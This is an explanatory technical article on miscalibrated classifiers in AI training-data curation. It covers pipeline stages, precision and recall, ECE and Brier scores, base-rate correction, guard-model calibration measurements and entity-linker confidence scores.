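# Miscalibrated classifiers in the curation of AI training data

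## Where automated classifiers sit in a training-data pipeline

A large language model learns most of what it knows from its pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train it. Developers run this text through automated classifiers, which assign a document, sentence or name to a class such as "English", "spam" or "hateful", and then label, keep or delete the text accordingly. Many classifiers give each item a score between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the item belongs to the class. If a classifier is miscalibrated, its scores don't match the actual frequencies. For example, perhaps only a third of the pages with a score of 0.9 belong to the class.

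There are too many documents for people to do this sorting by reading. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched about 410 million documents for biology that could help someone build a weapon. At one minute per document, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,400 years to read them all. That corpus was modest, at about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

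### From crawl to training set

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open pretraining corpora, contains a copy of a university web page that explains how manufacturers make flu vaccine. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language model of that name, gives an unusually full account of what happens to such pages next.

The first step is text extraction, in which a program removes a page's code and layout and keeps the prose. Common Crawl also offers already extracted plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026) rejects it for its Turkish model because it still contains menus and boilerplate.

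Crude filters come next. The Olmo team dropped pages whose web addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repetition, and a small classifier identified each page's language so that only English pages stayed. These steps reduced the number of documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion.

Deduplication removed more. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left. Removing these, then near-copies and passages that recur across pages, reduced the set to 9.7 billion documents.

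If the vaccine page has survived, two classifiers now tag it. One sorts each document into one of 24 topics, and the other scores its quality. The team trained the quality classifier to tell chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web pages, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. The team then divided each topic's documents into twenty tiers by score, which gave 480 bins.

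The last step, mixing, sets how much of each bin goes into the training data. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did, and used the results to choose the proportions. The mix included extra copies of pages from the better tiers. It held 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty in the crawl.

Safety filtering has no fixed place in this sequence. For Olmo 3's web pages, it consisted mainly of the address blocklist at the start. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes safety as one of several properties that a fine-tuned language model scores in every document, along with factual accuracy and grammar. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter over a corpus that others had already deduplicated and filtered for quality. The order of other stages varies too. Reflection removed exact duplicates right after text extraction, before any filtering,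 which reduced its 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion.

### Three kinds of classifier

An entity tagger lists the names in a text, each with a score and, in the fuller systems, a link to a record in a database such as Wikidata. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tagged the whole of English Wikipedia this way. In their example, an article on the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" sometimes means his team and sometimes the city. The tagger linked "Buffalo" to the team in a phrase about his career, with a score of 1.0, and to the city in a mention of a children's hospital there, with a score of 0.98. The tags index the text without removing any of it. A researcher can use the index to find every passage about the team that a model was trained on, including passages that say only "the team", and then test whether the model learned more about things that appeared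 more often in its training data.

Toxicity filters flag or score a document or sentence for hateful, abusive or sexual content, and developers mostly use the results to delete such text. Some filters are word lists and others are trained classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found both when they surveyed 55 technical reports on language models for *What Are They Filtering Out?*

A hazardous-content classifier works the same way but looks for dangerous knowledge, which can appear in polite prose. O'Brien and colleagues' filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and flags any document that contains at least two of them. A page on flu vaccines could easily contain "inactivated vaccine" and "viral evolution", which are both on the list. The pipeline would then check the page further or, in its stricter version, remove it.

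### Word lists, small classifiers and prompted models

Much of the design depends on how much compute each method needs. A word list needs only a text search, which takes very little compute on ordinary processors, but it ignores what a sentence means.

A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples. The simplest in common use, fastText, works from words and short runs of words. *FLUX* (2026), a study of data curation, reports that a fastText pass over a dataset takes under an hour, while classifiers built from language models need far more computing for the same dataset. Somewhat larger neural classifiers read words in context and need more computing than fastText. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran one only on the roughly 8% of documents that their blocklist had flagged. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

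Prompting a general-purpose language model to judge each document takes a lot of computation. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI compared a prompted model with 32 billion parameters to a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its answers. The large model labelled 1.4 documents per second on each graphics processor (GPU), while the small one labelled 70. Labelling 23.6 billion documents with the small model took about 90,000 GPU-hours. The large model would have taken around 4.7 million GPU-hours, or more than a year on the 512 GPUs the company used.

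Prompted language models mostly work on samples or smaller collections. The Olmo team did prompt one to look for personal data in its roughly 156 million PDFs, but showed it only the first page of each. More often, developers use a large model to label a sample, then train a small classifier on those labels and run it across the corpus, as Essential AI did.

On average, the small model labels pages nearly as well as the model it copies, but it can do much worse on individual kinds of label. Essential AI measured how well each model agreed with two stronger ones, using a chance-corrected score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On a random sample of pages, the small model averaged 0.71 across twelve kinds of label, against 0.74 for the model it copies. But on one of the twelve, whether the extraction step had damaged the text, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27.

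Entity tagging takes a lot of compute for a different reason. The tagger has to resolve every mention in a document, not just label the document once. Gottesman and colleagues ran eight GPUs for five days to tag 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, tagging Olmo 3's mix of nearly six trillion tokens would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours.

### Counting the errors

To use a classifier's score, developers must set a threshold. The pipeline then acts on pages that score above it, or below it if the score measures a desirable property. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used a threshold of 0.87 for the language classifier in the second round of checks on its Portuguese corpus. A page that scored 0.86 would fail, even though it might differ little from one that passed with 0.88.

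With a threshold in place, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a filter for hazardous text runs over 10,000 documents, of which 100 are truly hazardous (the numbers are invented):

| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deleted | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Kept | 20 | 9,820 | 9,840 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 80 harmless documents that the filter deleted are false positives. The 20 hazardous ones that it kept are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserved the flag, 80 out of 160, or 50%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter caught, 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

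F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62

Plain accuracy would be useless here, because the filter classifies 9,900 of 10,000 documents correctly (99%), and a filter that never flags anything would have the same accuracy.

Another limitation of F1 is that it weights precision and recall equally. A filter with 80% precision and 50% recall also scores 0.62, but it would delete only about a dozen harmless documents and leave 50 hazardous ones in the corpus. Whether that is better or worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which F1 doesn't measure.

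All of these figures also depend on how the truly hazardous documents are identified, and at this scale another language model often does the labelling. Reflection trained its quality classifier on several hundred thousand labels from a prompted model, after checking that model against a small set that people had picked by hand. Precision against such labels measures how often the classifier agrees with the labelling model, so it reflects the classifier's accuracy only to the extent that the labels are correct.

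### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Precision, recall and F1 describe a classifier at one threshold. To judge the scores as a whole, developers often measure how well they rank examples, usually with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every member scores above every non-member. Reflection's quality classifier had an AUC of 0.949 on a sample of ordinary web pages. Two widely used open classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, had AUCs of 0.595 and 0.664 on the same pages.

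An AUC of 0.949 is good, but it doesn't determine how likely a document with a given score is to belong to the class. If a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 documents, of which 300 belong to the class, and 0.1 to another 9,000, of which 9 belong, its AUC is also 0.949. But a document scored 0.9 has a 30% chance of belonging, and one scored 0.1 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Adding up the scores to estimate how many members the collection holds would give 1,800, when there are 309.

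A miscalibrated classifier can rank examples correctly even though its scores don't match observed frequencies. Tests of ranking can't detect this. For example, squaring every score would change the values but not their order, so the AUC would stay the same.

Miscalibration does no harm when scores are used only to rank documents, as when Reflection and the Olmo team sorted documents into tiers. Reflection's figures don't suggest that its classifier is miscalibrated, and its use of the scores didn't require checking. Miscalibration becomes a problem when someone relies on the value of the score itself, for instance by deleting everything above 0.5 because that sounds like "more likely than not", by carrying a threshold over from one corpus to another, or by using the scores to estimate how much dangerous text a filter has missed.

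The same mistake is easy to make with entity tags. In the index that Gottesman and colleagues built, a mention can carry up to three scores. A hyperlink counts as 1 by definition. The tool that connects phrases like "the team" to a name gives 1.0 when every linked name in the group points to the same record. Only the third score, such as the 0.98 for the city of Buffalo, is a model's confidence in its answer. All three range from 0 to 1, and the search tool ranks its results by their average. That seems reasonable for ranking, but the average would be a poor estimate of how many of the tags are correct.

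Both kinds of error affect the model. When a filter deletes harmless text, the model never learns from it, and the amounts can be large. Reflection applied a set of rule-based filters, which many pipelines run early on, to technical web pages it had chosen to keep. At their standard thresholds, the filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the text in mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens. These were simple rules about the form of a page, not trained classifiers, but a classifier with a badly set threshold can also remove a large share of the text associated with a subject or a group of people.

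When a filter misses dangerous text, the model may learn what its developers meant to keep from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much to reduce how much dangerous text they missed.

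## What a calibrated score is, and why rare content makes calibration hard

A score above 0.5 means "more likely than not" only if the scores are calibrated. Let S be the score a classifier gives a document, and let Y be 1 if the document truly belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

In other words, 80% of the documents that score 0.8 belong to the class, 30% of those that score 0.3 do, and so on.

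These percentages are frequencies in some collection of documents, so a classifier is calibrated only relative to a particular collection. The same scores can be right on a test set and badly wrong on a web crawl.

Calibration also depends on who decides Y. Suppose three of five annotators find a sentence abusive. A score of 0.6 describes their opinions exactly, but if the dataset records only the majority verdict, Y is 1 and the score looks too low. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*. They compare scores with the labels in the dataset, so their measurements can't be better than those labels.

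Much of the research on neural networks defines calibration slightly differently, comparing the probability of whichever class the model picks, known as its confidence, with how often the pick is right. A page that scores 0.1 for "hazardous" counts as a pick of "harmless" with a confidence of 0.9. When hazardous pages are rare, nearly all picks are "harmless" and nearly all are right, so confidence can match accuracy closely even if the few high hazard scores are badly miscalibrated.

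### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts labelled documents into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, the diagram plots the share of documents that belong to the class against the bin's average score. Calibrated scores give points along the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

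ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of documents in bin b, N is the total, f_b is the share of the bin that belongs to the class, and s_b is the bin's average score. Take the earlier example of a classifier that gives 0.9 to 1,000 documents, of which 300 belong to the class, and 0.1 to another 9,000, of which 9 belong:

ECE = 0.1 × |0.3 − 0.9| + 0.9 × |0.001 − 0.1| ≈ 0.149

So the scores are off by about 15 percentage points on average. The larger of the two gaps, 60 points, is the one that matters to a developer who deletes everything scored above 0.8.

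The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and truth, and needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

In the example, the Brier score is 0.067. Changing the scores from 0.9 to 0.3 and from 0.1 to 0.001 would calibrate the classifier perfectly and bring its ECE to zero, but the Brier score would only fall to 0.022. The rest remains because a score of 0.3, even when accurate, leaves doubt about each document. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and how well the classifier separates the classes, and *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) warns against reading metrics of this type as direct measures of calibration.

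ECE, by contrast, does not measure how well a classifier separates documents in the class from the rest. In the example, 309 of 10,000 documents belong to the class. A classifier that gave every document a score of 0.0309 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores could not be used to filter documents because they would all be the same.

### Why trained networks are often overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true. They compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one on images from 100 categories. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its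 accuracy.

Their explanation starts with the log loss, which training usually minimises. For each example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more certain. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 on a correct label cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network still makes mistakes on new data, but now with very high scores. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the fit of the probabilities got worse. A developer who picks the most accurate version of a classifier may therefore pick a badly calibrated one.

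Guo and colleagues also found that calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They didn't claim to have shown that these factors cause miscalibration.

The same pattern appears in current language models. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions. Its ECE reached a minimum early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. Ordinary fine-tuning ended with 81.3% accuracy and an ECE of 17.2%. When they added terms to the loss that kept the model close to its own early state, it ended with 80.9% accuracy and an ECE of 3.6%. Removing most of the overconfidence therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

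Calibration gets worse on material unlike the training data. After fine-tuning on an easier set of science questions, Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.5% on that set and 25.4% on a set of common-sense questions.

Calibration also depends on how the model was trained. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tends to produce more accurate but overconfident models, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on labelled answers, gives better calibration but smaller gains in accuracy. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the quality of confidence scores also changed considerably with the number of passes over the data and the number of training examples. Two filters built from the same base model and the same kind of labels could therefore need different thresholds. *Towards Universal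 Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes modern language models as typically overconfident also when they are prompted to classify without any fine-tuning.

Even small, simple classifiers can be overconfident. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with a large dataset and few parameters. The fastText classifiers that many pipelines use are closely related to logistic regression.

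Rare classes bring a further difficulty, because developers often compensate for a shortage of positive examples by repeating them or giving them more weight. Henning and colleagues tested this with BERT, a fairly small language model, on about 800,000 news articles with 103 possible topic labels. They measured calibration separately for each label and averaged the results:

| Training method | F1, averaged over labels | Calibration error, all labels | Calibration error, rare labels |
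|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 67.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Repeating examples of rarer labels | 68.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Extra weight on positives, set by label frequency | 67.2 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The errors are in percentage points, and rare labels are those with fewer than 100 training examples. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently. It matched repetition on F1 but had little more than half the calibration error, which a developer who looked only at F1 would have missed.

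### Correcting for the base rate

Repeating positive examples or collecting extra ones makes the positive class look more common than it is. Filter developers often have little choice but to do this. If one page in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain about ten hazardous ones, too few to train on. So developers may build a training set that is half hazardous, and the classifier then learns probabilities that are right for that mix.

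There is a simple correction, which is easiest to derive in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. By Bayes' theorem, for a document x,

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a text is among hazardous documents than among harmless ones. The second is the odds of the base rate. Suppose that hazardous documents look the same in the training set as in the corpus, and that harmless ones do too. Then the likelihood ratio is the same in both places. In the training set,

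scored odds = likelihood ratio × training odds

and in the corpus,

true odds = likelihood ratio × corpus odds

Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

true odds = scored odds × (corpus odds ÷ training odds)

Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, give the same correction for any number of classes.

Now suppose a classifier trained on data that is half positive runs on a corpus where 1 document in 1,000 is positive. A score of 0.9 means scored odds of 9. The training odds are 1 and the corpus odds are 1/999, so the true odds are 9/999, and only about 0.9% of documents that score 0.9 are positive. A document would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being positive, and about 0.9999 to have a 90% chance.

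Precision falls for the same reason. Take a filter that catches 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| | Balanced test | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Truly hazardous | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous and flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless but flagged | 50 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The filter is the same in both columns. Its recall is 95% in both, and its AUC would also be the same, because neither measure depends on how common the class is. To reach even 50% precision in the corpus at that recall, the filter could flag at most 950 of the 999,000 harmless documents, or fewer than one in a thousand.

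Correcting the scores reduces the total number of errors, but may increase the kind that a safety filter is meant to avoid. *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) describes a simulation with 8,000 examples of one class and 2,000 of another, classified by a model built for equal numbers. The correction cut the overall error rate from 15.9% to 11.2%, but errors on the rarer class rose from 319 to 756, because the model now needed stronger evidence to assign an example to that class. A developer who considers missing hazardous text worse than losing harmless text can correct the scores and set the threshold well below 0.5, which at least makes the tradeoff explicit.

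The correction needs an estimate of the corpus base rate, which is hard to get for rare content. It also needs scores that were calibrated on the training mix. If the classifier was overconfident, so that only 70% of documents scoring 0.9 were positive on a balanced test, the true share in the corpus is about 0.23%, a quarter of what the formula gives.

The formula's weakest assumption is probably that each class looks the same in the training set and the corpus. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes a pure change in base rates, which Bayes' theorem can correct, from changes in the relationship between texts and labels, which are generally hard to adapt to. A filter's harmless training examples might be news stories and recipes, while the corpus also contains virology lecture notes, which are harmless but look much more like hazardous text. High-scoring harmless pages would then be more common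 than expected from the training set, and the true probability that a page scoring 0.9 is hazardous would be even lower than the formula gives. The formula shows how large the problem is, but developers still need to label documents from the corpus itself.

### Why a low ECE over a whole corpus means little

A classifier that gives every document a score of 0 catches no hazardous documents, yet its ECE and Brier score can look excellent. In a corpus where 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous, all the documents fall into one bin, where the average score is 0 and the true share of hazardous documents is 0.001. The ECE and the Brier score are therefore both 0.001.

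If the filter that catches 95% of hazardous documents gives 0.95 to everything it flags and 0.05 to everything else, it is perfectly calibrated on the balanced test. On the corpus, however, its ECE is about 0.095, or 95 times that of the useless classifier. The base-rate correction changes the two scores to about 0.019 and 0.00005, which brings the ECE to zero without changing which documents the filter can catch.

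A classifier can also have a low ECE and still make large errors on the pages that a filter deletes. Suppose 1,000 pages in a million score about 0.9, and only 100 of them are hazardous. The gap between the score and the frequency of hazardous pages is 0.8, but these pages' bin holds only 0.1% of the corpus, so it adds 0.0008 to the ECE. Deleting those pages would remove nine harmless ones for every hazardous one.

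Developers need to check calibration near the threshold. They can have people label pages that score just above and below it, then compare the share of hazardous pages with the scores. About 400 labelled pages from a narrow band are enough to estimate that share to within roughly five percentage points. A random sample of 400 pages from the whole corpus would most likely contain no hazardous pages.

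Even a test set built for the purpose can mislead if the bins are badly chosen. Henning and colleagues found that with bins of equal width, 73% of the non-empty bins for their news labels held ten articles or fewer, too few to estimate a frequency reliably. If the bins instead hold equal numbers of articles, nearly all of them fill with scores close to 0, and a single wide bin holds everything from doubtful cases to near-certain ones. With these bins, rarer labels looked better calibrated largely because they were rare.

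Henning and colleagues instead binned the predicted positives and predicted negatives separately and gave every bin equal weight. This cut the share of tiny bins to 22%. They split the scores at 0.5 by default, but suggest splitting at the threshold in use to learn how reliable the scores are on either side of it, which is usually what a filter's developer wants to know.

### Calibration within groups

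A classifier can be calibrated on a corpus as a whole and miscalibrated on every part of it. Calibration within groups is the stricter condition that, for every score s and every group g,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

The groups might be languages, dialects, websites or topics. Suppose a toxicity filter gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of comments in two dialects, and 95% of those comments are toxic in one dialect but only 65% in the other. Overall, 80% are toxic, so the filter looks perfectly calibrated at that score, even though the score is 15 points too low for the first dialect and 15 points too high for the second.

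Henning and colleagues describe the same effect between labels. If researchers pool the scores for all labels before calculating the error, overconfidence on one label can cancel underconfidence on another. A user may then trust the score for a particular label because the classifier is well calibrated overall.

Different base rates are enough to cause this. Suppose a classifier reads a page's text but not its address, and two websites use the same wording as each other for hazardous pages and for harmless ones. On one site 1 page in 100 is hazardous, and on the other 1 in 10,000. If the classifier learned from a balanced training set, a page that scores 0.9 has about an 8.3% chance of being hazardous on the first site and a 0.09% chance on the second. A correction based on the two sites' average base rate would be wrong for both. Calibrating each group separately would fix the scores, but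 a filter could still flag some groups more often than others, which is a separate concern with toxicity filters.

### Measurements on guard models

A brief literature search found no pretraining filter whose developers had published an ECE or a reliability diagram, though the search was too limited to show that none exists. Reflection and Essential AI published an AUC and a rate of agreement with stronger models for their classifiers, but neither figure measures calibration. Outsiders can't always test calibration themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) notes that some closed services, including Azure's, don't give developers the probability scores that such tests need.

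Among safety classifiers with published calibration results, the closest to those used in data curation are guard models, which screen the prompts users send to a chatbot and the responses it gives. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). Most guard models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the researchers used the probabilities of those words as the score. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Several models gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

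Individual results varied widely around the averages. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on the harmful requests in a benchmark called HarmBench. WildGuard had a higher ECE on OpenAI's set (33.8%) than on HarmBench (6.3%). Some of this variation probably comes from the different shares of harmful prompts in the two sets. High accuracy didn't guarantee good calibration. On prompts that attackers had written to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

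A single word could also change the scores substantially. Llama Guard assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was blank, but only 18.2% when the prompt was just the word "unsafe".

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 newer and older guard models, including the team's own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe, then compares the two instead of predicting a verdict. This comparison estimates the likelihood ratio in the base-rate formula. The model's standard score assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a developer could in principle replace that assumption with the base rate of a corpus.

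The table gives results for five of the models. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks unsafe items above safe ones. The AUPRC figures are averages over six benchmarks. The ECE averages also include a seventh benchmark, which contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard model | AUPRC (%) | Average ECE | ECE on harmless prompts |
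|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 0.0875 | 0.151 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 0.0951 | 0.075 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 0.1091 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 0.1384 | 0.235 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 0.1979 | 0.064 |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of all 13 models, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks. Qwen3Guard ranked texts best, but its scores were less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's, and it made more mistakes with over 90% confidence.

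The last column is the closest to a web corpus, since none of its prompts are harmful. ShieldGemma 2B did best there, classifying 97.5% of the prompts correctly, but largely because it flags so little, which makes it close to the classifier that always outputs 0. Its average F1 on the other six benchmarks was only 35%.

Guard models that reason before they answer can have a different problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested guards that handle images as well as text, and found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless items, that guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A corpus filter would need an even stricter threshold, because if 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous, flagging 1% of the harmless ones means about ten false alarms for every hazardous document in the corpus. A developer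 can't tune a threshold in that range if almost all the high scores are the same.

The causes of miscalibration should carry over to data filters, because developers train filters with similar loss functions and then run them on text with a very different base rate. The ECE figures should not carry over, because guard benchmarks consist of prompts and replies, many of them harmful and some written to get past the guard, whereas filters mostly process ordinary web pages. Many filters are also much smaller models. Henning and colleagues' BERT classifier, with its average error of 7.8 points, is closer to them in size and in the text it classifies. But its training and test articles came from the same news collection, so that figure leaves out most of the base-rate shift that occurs when a filter is run on the web.

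## Entity taggers and the errors they make

A filter usually scores a whole document, but an entity tagger scores individual mentions. Tagging takes several steps, and the score often reflects only the last one.

### From a name to a record

*Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking* (Broscheit, 2019) describes the three usual steps of entity linking. Mention detection finds stretches of text that may name something, such as "Washington" in a news story. Candidate generation looks up the records the name could refer to, such as the president, the capital and the state. Disambiguation uses the context to pick one. Later steps can't repair earlier mistakes, because the tagger can't link a mention it overlooked or choose a record that isn't among the candidates.

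Many mentions are pronouns or descriptions rather than names. An article may name the Buffalo Bills once and then use "the team" and "their". A coreference program groups expressions that refer to the same thing, but it doesn't identify the thing, so a hyperlink or an entity linker has to supply a record for at least one name in the group. One wrong link can then give every pronoun in the group the wrong record.

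### What "confidence" means in two entity linkers

DBpedia Spotlight links text to DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Mendes, Jakob and colleagues (2011), in *DBpedia Spotlight*, describe how it finds mentions by matching text against a dictionary of Wikipedia titles and alternative names. To choose between candidates, it compares the paragraph with Wikipedia paragraphs that link to each one, and gives more weight to words that separate the candidates:

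weight of a word = log(number of candidates ÷ number of candidates associated with the word)

If "U.S.A." appears with all three Washingtons, its weight is log(3/3), or zero. A word that appears with only one of them has a weight of log 3, about 1.1. The best version also uses how often Wikipedia links with the text "Washington" lead to each candidate.

Spotlight users set a "confidence" between 0 and 1. At 0.7, the tool applies a cutoff below which 70% of the wrong links fell in a development set of 100,000 Wikipedia examples. It also requires the best candidate to score clearly higher than the runner-up. The setting therefore describes the share of errors removed. It is easy to mistake for the probability that a remaining link is correct, which depends on the text.

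Suppose the tool gets 800 of 1,000 links right, and the 0.7 setting removes 70% of the wrong links and 25% of the right ones. That leaves 600 right and 60 wrong, so 91% of the remaining links are correct. On harder text, where the tool gets 300 of 1,000 links right, the same removal rates leave 225 right and 210 wrong, so only 52% are correct.

A confidence setting chosen for one version of Spotlight can't safely be reused with another. Mendes (2014) told a mailing list that the tool's two public versions computed confidence differently and had different ranges. The example requests in that message set confidence to 0.4 for one version and 0.9 for the other, on the same sentence.

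Mendes and colleagues tested disambiguation on 155,000 Wikipedia links with ambiguous names. Spotlight chose the right record for 80.5% of them, compared with 55.1% for always picking the most common meaning. They also ran the whole tool on 30 paragraphs from the *New York Times*, where it had to find the mentions as well. Its best F1 on those paragraphs was 56%, at a confidence setting of 0.6.

ReFinED is a newer linker, which Gottesman and colleagues used to tag Wikipedia. As Ayoola, Tyagi and colleagues (2022), in *ReFinED*, explain, it considers up to 30 candidates per mention and combines three signals for each:

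- whether the candidate's type fits the context, so that a sentence about football favours a sports team over a city
- how well the candidate's short description matches the mention in context
- how often the name refers to that candidate in general

ReFinED gives an extra option, "none of these", a fixed score of zero before it converts the scores into probabilities. Its confidence is therefore relative to the list of candidates. A score of 0.98 for the city of Buffalo means the city gets 98% of the probability among the listed candidates and "none of these". Ayoola and colleagues gave the model the correct mention boundaries during training, so the score doesn't account for the chance that the mention isn't real. They also trained it with log loss, which can make scores overconfident.

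ReFinED was tested for F1 and accuracy, not calibration. On a set of MSNBC news stories, the version trained only on Wikipedia had an F1 of 94.4% when the test supplied the entity mentions and 70.0% when the model had to find them. A developer who sees only the higher figure would badly underestimate the errors in a full tagging run.

### Measured calibration of name recognisers

Researchers have measured calibration directly for name recognisers, which mark names and their types but don't link them to records. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, tested three sizes of GLiNER, a widely used recogniser, on 300 newswire sentences, 300 user-written posts and 93 long articles. The table gives the expected calibration error for each:

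| Model | Newswire | User-written posts | Long articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER-small | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GLiNER-medium | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GLiNER-large | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The scores were too high in every case, by 24 to 47 percentage points on average. They still ranked predictions fairly well, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. A single correction factor, fitted to labelled examples, cut the error on long articles from 0.45 to 0.28 for the medium model. The samples are small, but *E-NER* (2023) also found that ordinary confidence scores in name recognition were too high. *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) reports that a recogniser's loss on held-out news text began to rise after about ten passes over the training data, even as its F1 kept improving. Guo and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image classifiers.

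*Boundary Smoothing* computes expected calibration error only over the entities that the model predicts. This is a natural choice, since an overlooked name has no score, but a recogniser could miss half the names in a corpus and still have an error of zero by this measure.

Not all matching methods are overconfident. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) studies record linkage, a related task in which programs match entries across databases. One method's probabilities were too low when it matched names across writing systems, while an older statistical method was well calibrated on voter records from North Carolina. These results don't transfer directly to text, but they suggest that developers can't assume they know whether an entity linker's scores are too high or too low.

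The labels used in such tests also contain errors. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) paid workers to check links in eight popular entity-linking datasets, some from the datasets' own labels and others from two automatic linkers. The workers approved nearly all of the links, and between 10% and 70% of the entities they approved, depending on the dataset, were missing from the original labels. A standard test counts a correct link to an unlabelled entity as an error, which makes a tagger look less accurate and more overconfident than it is. But the approval rates are probably too high, because people tend to accept what they're shown and only one worker checked each task.

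### LMEnt: three sources of tags for Wikipedia

Gottesman and colleagues combined these parts into a complete tagging system to build LMEnt, an index of about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia. Hyperlinks supplied 115 million mentions, ReFinED 203 million, and the coreference program Maverick 310 million. The counts total more than 400 million because the sources often found the same mention.

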